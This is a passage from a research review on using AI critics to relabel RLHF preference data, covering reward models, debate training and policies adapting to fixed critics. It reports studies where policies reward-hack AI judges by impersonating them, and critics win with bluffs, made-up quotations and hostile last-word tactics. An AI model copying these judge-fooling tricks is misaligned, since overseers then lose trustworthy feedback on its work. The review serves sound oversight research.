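The experiments with AI alone suggest that the right answer would rarely have been found on those. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two wrong answers, it found the right one 1.1% of the time. At the next two levels, where it compared two wrong critiques, it did so 1.6% and 1.3% of the time. Gemma 2 9B started at 13.6% and fell to 4.8% and then 2.7%. Even with one right and one wrong input, neither model chose correctly more than 56% of the time at any level. Both models are small and old, and current ones would probably do better, but they would face the same difficulty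 when no earlier step has mentioned the real flaw.

DeepSeek's system shows that a second layer of checks can remove invented flaws and poor explanations. To label each new proof, Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of it and had the model check every reported flaw several times. If the checks confirmed enough of the harshest analyses, the proof received their low score. If they confirmed only a few, the team discarded the proof or sent it to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. But the system labels a proof correct when no analysis contains a valid objection, so if every analysis misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as correct.

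### Flaws spread over a long work

A critique is easiest to check when it points to one place in an answer. Long answers can have flaws that a labeler can't confirm by checking any single claim.

Even in a proof, the first mistake may not be the important one. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from easily corrected ones, because minor slips often came before the fatal error. If a critic stops at the first slip, the labeler may confirm it, decide that it hardly matters and approve a proof that fails later.

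Other errors are inconsistencies between distant parts of a document. A report might count customers by household in its second section and by person in its seventh. Each section is fine on its own, so critics that each read only one section would miss the problem. A critic that reads the whole report can make the inconsistency easy to check by quoting both passages. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could expose such inconsistencies, or a hidden confound in an experiment, but they tested critics only on code and puzzles.

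Repeated passes help when a critic can recognise an error but sometimes overlooks it. The checker that Kong and colleagues built for their benchmark accepts a proof only if all eight passes accept it. If each pass had an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. But if each pass also had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the checker would reject 34% of sound proofs. If the model can't recognise the flaw, the extra passes only add false rejections.

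When an answer omits something, as in the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test, the critic and the labeler have no passage to quote. If someone lists what the answer should contain before anyone reads the answer, both can check it against that list.

Small doubts that add up are even harder to catch. Suppose a forecast depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 97% likely to be true. The chance that all of them hold is only 54%. A critic can question each assumption, but the labeler will find each one reasonable and reject the complaint, and after 20 rejections may feel more confident in the forecast than before. To label the forecast correctly, someone has to consider the assumptions together and check whether the stated confidence accounts for their combined uncertainty. That requires a reader with time to review the whole answer, and a labeling form with a question about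 the conclusion as well as the individual claims.

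## Do assisted labels produce a better reward model and a better policy?

Catching more errors is useful only if the corrected labels change what the policy learns. A relabeling round might correct too few labels to affect the reward model, or the policy might start exploiting a different flaw that nobody has corrected. The most direct test would be to collect labels on the same answers with and without critiques, then train a reward model and a policy on each set. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal test of CriticGPT but too expensive to run. We know of no published study that has since run it with human labelers.

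Other studies have tested parts of this question. Some compare reward models trained on labels that people made with different amounts of help. Others train copies of the same policy on either original or corrected labels, or train a policy on the verdicts of an AI judge assisted by a critic.

### Human labels made with search, code execution and AI assistants

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork AI built a series of reward models by correcting existing preference data. The team gathered pairs of answers from more than 40 public collections and ran a three-step process eight times.

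1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labeled, and tested it on pairs that people had labeled.
2. They searched a pool of unchecked pairs for ones similar to those in the test, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly.
3. Language models labeled the pairs from the search, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples. People labeled further pairs for the next test.

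The number of similar pairs that the search returns depends on *p*, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. The search returns eight pairs when *p* is 0.5 or less, and 8·(1 − *p*), rounded up, when *p* is higher. For example, it returns eight pairs for one that the reward model got wrong, four for one that it got right with 60% confidence, and one for one that it got right with 95% confidence.

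This rule finds cases where the reward model is confidently wrong, which selection by uncertainty tends to miss. But it relies on the human labels, so if people and the reward model overlook the same flaw, the pair counts as a success and the search returns few others like it.

Skywork therefore gave its annotators a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and use a language model to run any code. They could consult AI assistants, including ones specialised in mathematics or programming, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

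To measure the effect of this help, the researchers had the same annotators label three sets of pairs, each in a different way. They then measured how much each set improved a starting reward model.

| What annotators worked with | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
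| Full protocol, with search, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first gain, 0.4 points, could simply reflect which pairs were in the set, since reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.7-point difference between plain labeling and labeling with guidelines is barely larger than that. The full protocol's result is 2.1 points above the next best, a gap that is harder to attribute to the choice of pairs.

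We can't tell which part of the protocol produced the gain. The protocol introduced search, code execution, AI assistants and detailed rules together, and annotators may have improved with practice. The rest of Skywork's method also stayed in place, including the language models that learn from human-labeled examples, so some of the gain may have come from better AI labels. The experiment covered only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process for each labeling method would have taken too long.

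A related test by the same team suggests that the combination matters. When language models filtered the new data alone, the score rose by only 0.1, less than with any of the three kinds of human labeling. The test used language models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better alone.

The project also shows some benefit from reversing wrong labels instead of deleting the pairs. Skywork's process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. When the team reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them back, the average score of its best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the score rose from 86.5 to 93.5. An earlier Skywork model of the same size had scored 49.3 there. More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to an early version had not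 improved on the starting model.

None of this was a full reward refresh, because the answers came from public collections rather than from a policy in training. A better benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Liu and colleagues point out that when reward models' scores rose from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, a standard test, their scores on other benchmarks often didn't improve.

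### Training on the critique as well as the choice

An ordinary reward model learns only which answer the labeler preferred. When one of two programs has a subtle bug, the programs probably also differ in length, layout and comments, and the reward model can't learn from a single label which difference mattered. The critique identifies that difference. Labelers in an assisted round have already read and edited the critique, so developers could use it as additional training data.

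This is easiest with a generative reward model, which writes a critique of both answers before choosing one. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding it for the right choice, but like DeepSeek's proof checker, it can then choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong models typically gave a flawed critique with 20–30% of their correct choices. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

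Their remedy is to compare the model's critique with one a person wrote about the same pair. A wrong choice earns no reward, and a right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the model's critique raises enough of the person's main points. On HelpSteer3, a public dataset that includes human critiques, two small models trained this way did better than the same models trained on choices alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique. They kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed, and the results were about as good as with human critiques for every pair.

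However, the method can also teach the reward model the labeler's blind spots. It measures overlap with the F1 score and pays the bonus only above 0.5. Suppose a person names one flaw, and the model names that flaw and two more. The model has found everything the person found, so its recall is 1, but only a third of its points match, so its precision is 1/3. Its score is

2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5,

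which earns no bonus, even if both additional flaws are real and the person missed them. Rewarding recall alone would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues found that it tended to cause reward hacking.

An October 2026 paper uses a different score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover. A checking model then counts how many points the reward model's critique covers correctly (*m*), leaves out (*u*) or gets wrong (*e*), and the critique's score is

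2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A misstated point is penalized twice as heavily as a missing one. Reporting a flaw that isn't on the checklist carries no penalty, so the model in the example would get full marks. The drawback is that inventing a flaw outside the checklist also carries no penalty.

Li and colleagues used 12,000 pairs with human critiques to train a model to write checklists for another 48,000 pairs that had only labels. With two base models, their method did better on seven reward-model benchmarks than training on choices alone or Wang and colleagues' method.

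In both studies, people wrote the critiques that served as the standard. In assisted relabeling, by contrast, labelers often leave the critic's comments unchanged, as CriticGPT's contractors did. A reward model trained on those comments would partly learn to imitate the critic, including any false alarms that labelers had accepted. Developers could reduce this risk by training only on comments that a test run or a source has confirmed, although this would exclude flaws that are hard to demonstrate.

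### Policies trained on corrected labels

The closest controlled test of how relabeling affects a policy comes from medicine. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, whose questions ask for a medical risk score based on a patient's notes. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to pick out the relevant facts and had written scripts to calculate the scores. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have confused hemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted the same value twice.

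To relabel the questions, the researchers ran five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each one, with web search and a Python tool but without the old label. They kept an answer if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. By this measure, at least 27% of the original test labels were probably wrong or belonged to questions asking for a score that nobody could calculate from the notes.

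Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the test questions on which the old and new labels disagreed most, usually without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the old one in 10, so the new label was still wrong by their standard in 13 of these difficult cases.

Finally, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones, and kept everything else the same.

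| Test questions | Trained on old labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that physicians had answered | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887, graded by the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had started at 28% on the physicians' questions, so training on the old labels also improved the model, but the new labels improved it considerably more. On related medical tests, the new labels' advantage shrank to about one point.

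The 13.5-point difference exaggerates the benefit for typical questions, because the researchers chose the 50 cases for their large disagreements. The second row covers a wider range, but the same method produced the training labels and graded the test, so a model that had learned the method's mistakes would look correct. The reported 95% interval for the 13.5-point difference (10.6 to 16.6) is surprisingly narrow for 50 questions. It seems to reflect variation between checkpoints late in training rather than the uncertainty from using so few questions.

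Still, this is good evidence that correcting many wrong labels can improve a policy. AI agents did the relabeling and physicians checked only a small part, so it didn't involve labelers reading critiques. Training compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer key, so there was no reward model to exploit. With a learned reward, some of the benefit might disappear as the policy finds the remaining errors.

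*RLTHF* offers some evidence by comparing policies trained on different preference labels. It trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model, and measured how often each policy's answers beat the starting model's. On a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behavior, the policy trained on AI labels won 49.2% of the time. Replacing a random 6% of the labels with human ones raised this to 52.5%, and using only human labels raised it to 55.7%. The paper's own method also replaced 6% of the labels, but it chose ones that were probably wrong and then used the corrected reward model to relabel the whole dataset. The resulting policy did better than the other three.

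The method beat fully human labels, which suggests that it removed some human errors too. But the comparison with random correction doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because only the targeted version relabeled the whole dataset with a reward model. The differences were also much smaller on a dataset of summaries, with 59.2% for AI labels and 60.2% for human labels.

### A critic that trains alongside the policy

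Elasky and colleagues did not test how critics affect training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a policy to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead of a person.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a fixed model weaker than the policy could become with training. It judged each solution eight times, and the policy's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train a third version for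 comparison.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between judged and verified rewards, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63). That is only about 2 percentage points. The stability after accuracy peaks is probably more useful, because developers without an answer key can't see when the peak has passed and so don't know when to stop training.

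The researchers measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The policy learned to add text that impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and these tricks did not appear, although the policy still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

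Some of the difference may come from slower training. To keep the debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. The debating policy therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks by any given step. The published 99.9% confidence that debate had the higher peak is also too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

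Another experiment is less open to the first objection because it compares two forms of debate. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic then relied heavily on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution. The judge was more reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique.

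Two smaller results bear on how developers collect labels. In a preliminary run without a critic, the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and the policy learned to exploit it faster. This is discouraging for reward models that learn from pairs. In another test, with only a fifth of the training problems, the policy's tricks for convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. A weakness that shows up on a few prompts could therefore affect the policy's answers to many others.

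### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

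A word limit makes subtle errors harder to explain. An expert can point out a wrong sign in ten words, but explaining why a proof fails in one unusual case may take several paragraphs. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and don't have a better solution yet.

The critic's usual instructions, to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer, didn't keep it honest either. Early in training it often conceded, but objecting earned it more reward, and later it rarely conceded. A critic rewarded instead for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong did reasonably well, so the model could recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge.

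*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme form of the same problem. The experiment used easier mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as solver and critic and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After the first 50 steps of that run, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

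The solver still became more accurate, and with the weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. One likely reason is that training compared eight attempts at the same problem, so the solver could benefit as long as the judge accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and after the critic turns hostile, the judge accepts 30% and 10%. Correct solutions still earn more on average, though the difference falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

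The same judge would make the labels much worse in a relabeling round. If it reviewed 1,000 approved answers, 200 of them flawed, it would reject 180 flawed answers and 560 sound ones. About three out of four rejections would be wrong, even though the judge could still help train a solver. Developers who want usable labels therefore have to measure label accuracy directly and can't infer it from the policy's progress.

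Wells and colleagues blame the debate's design, in which the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution and always had the last word. But the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues had both features, and its judge remained reliable. The word limit and the stronger judge may explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Wells and colleagues had to restrict their model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because it had nearly mastered its problems before training. Wells and colleagues show results from a single random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, so they treat the gain in accuracy as preliminary.

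Human labelers might resist bold text and angry language better than these judges did, but neither study tested that. Rewarding a critic for every comment that labelers accept would still be unwise, because it would encourage persuasive comments whether or not they were true, as the judge's verdicts did here.

### How a policy can adapt to a critic that stays the same

A relabeling project might well use the same critic for several refreshes. Training then leaves the flaws that the critic misses, just as it leaves those that labelers miss, so the critic can become less useful even if its skill hasn't changed.

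As an invented example, suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs for each refresh, and 200 of the first batch are flawed. Of these, 120 crash on unusual input and 80 have timing bugs. The critic catches all the crashing programs but misses all the timing bugs. Labelers miss the timing bugs too, so those programs keep receiving full reward. Assume that each refresh halves the number of crashing programs and increases the number with timing bugs by a quarter, as the policy shifts toward the kinds of program that still score well.

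| Refresh | Flaws the critic catches | Flaws it misses | All flawed programs | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| 3 | 30 | 125 | 155 | 19% |
| 4 | 15 | 156 | 171 | 9% |

Flaws fall by about 15%, despite a rise between the third and fourth refresh, but developers who look only at the critic's reports will think they have fallen by almost 90%.

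*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that policies adapt in this way. Its critic proposes a test that a program might fail, or picks out a claim in a biography that might be false. A separate validator then checks whether the program fails the test or the claim is false. If so, the critic gets the reward, and otherwise the policy does.

In the programming experiment, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. For a critic that trained alongside the policy, the share stayed above 39%. The policy's improvement, which would leave fewer errors to find, is a poor explanation for the fall on its own, because the policy with the updated critic finished with the higher score and its critic still found more errors. Wu and colleagues also saw the fixed critic's tests become minor variations of earlier ones.

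The effect on the policy's skill is less certain. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the updated one, gains of one and three problems.

The biographies give a clearer picture of how the policy adapted. The table shows averages for a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
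|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Critic with a random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With a fixed critic, the policy made fewer mistakes partly by writing fewer facts. This policy had the highest share of correct facts in the table, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have preferred it. But it left out correct facts that the untrained model would have included. With the updated critic, the policy wrote more correct facts and still removed most of the errors. The critic did not help when the validator gave random verdicts (last row).

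Studies disagree on how well a fixed critic works. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters on programming, logic and formal mathematics. Optimising the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both the solver and the critic. Kenton and colleagues report that fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary runs.

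The method of optimization may explain this disagreement. Gould and colleagues sampled many answers and selected the ones that did best, without retraining their models. This method can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally. Wells and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can gradually produce behavior that the original model would almost never have shown. A fixed critic might therefore work well when developers choose among a few dozen answers but fail after hundreds of training steps.

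All of these experiments used AI judges or automatic validators within a single training process. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing would happen over several refreshes with human labelers, but the experiments did not test this. It could happen more slowly, because labelers find some flaws on their own and the policy learns from the critic only through their labels.

### Keeping the critic useful over several refreshes

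Updating the critic has the best evidence, from both Wu and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues. The critic's training signal matters a great deal. *RLAC* rewarded its critic only when the validator confirmed an error, while the critics that exploited their judges were rewarded for winning the argument. For relabeling, developers could update the critic on flaws that an expert, a source or an independent test run has confirmed since the last update. It would then learn about the current policy's mistakes, but only those already found.

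Wells and colleagues suggest other changes to the debate itself, such as a large penalty when the solver can show that a critique is spurious, or requiring both sides to submit their final statements at the same time. They hadn't tested these changes when they published, and weren't sure whether such fixes would last or whether each would just lead to a new trick.

The idea that rotating critics would help is an inference from the finding that different models make partly different mistakes. In the invented example, if the developers switch to another critic at the third refresh and it notices 40% of the timing bugs, it would find 50 of them, more than all the flaws the original critic still catches. But models from different companies share many errors, so if developers keep rotating the same few critics, the policy can settle on flaws that all of them miss. Developers could detect this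 by keeping one critic out of training and using it only to check the results.

Developers can also see when the critic is failing if they repeat their random audits of unflagged answers at every refresh. In the invented example, suppose the critic raises no false flags and an expert checks 100 unflagged programs at each refresh without missing any flawed ones. The expert should find about 9 flawed programs at the first refresh and about 13 at the third.

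On their own, those two counts are too close to prove that anything has changed. Combined with the critic's own reports, they put its recall between about 45% and 76% at the first refresh and between about 13% and 30% at the third, so the decline would be clear despite the small samples. The auditor has to be someone who can recognise timing bugs, and the programs they catch can then be used to train the next version of the critic.
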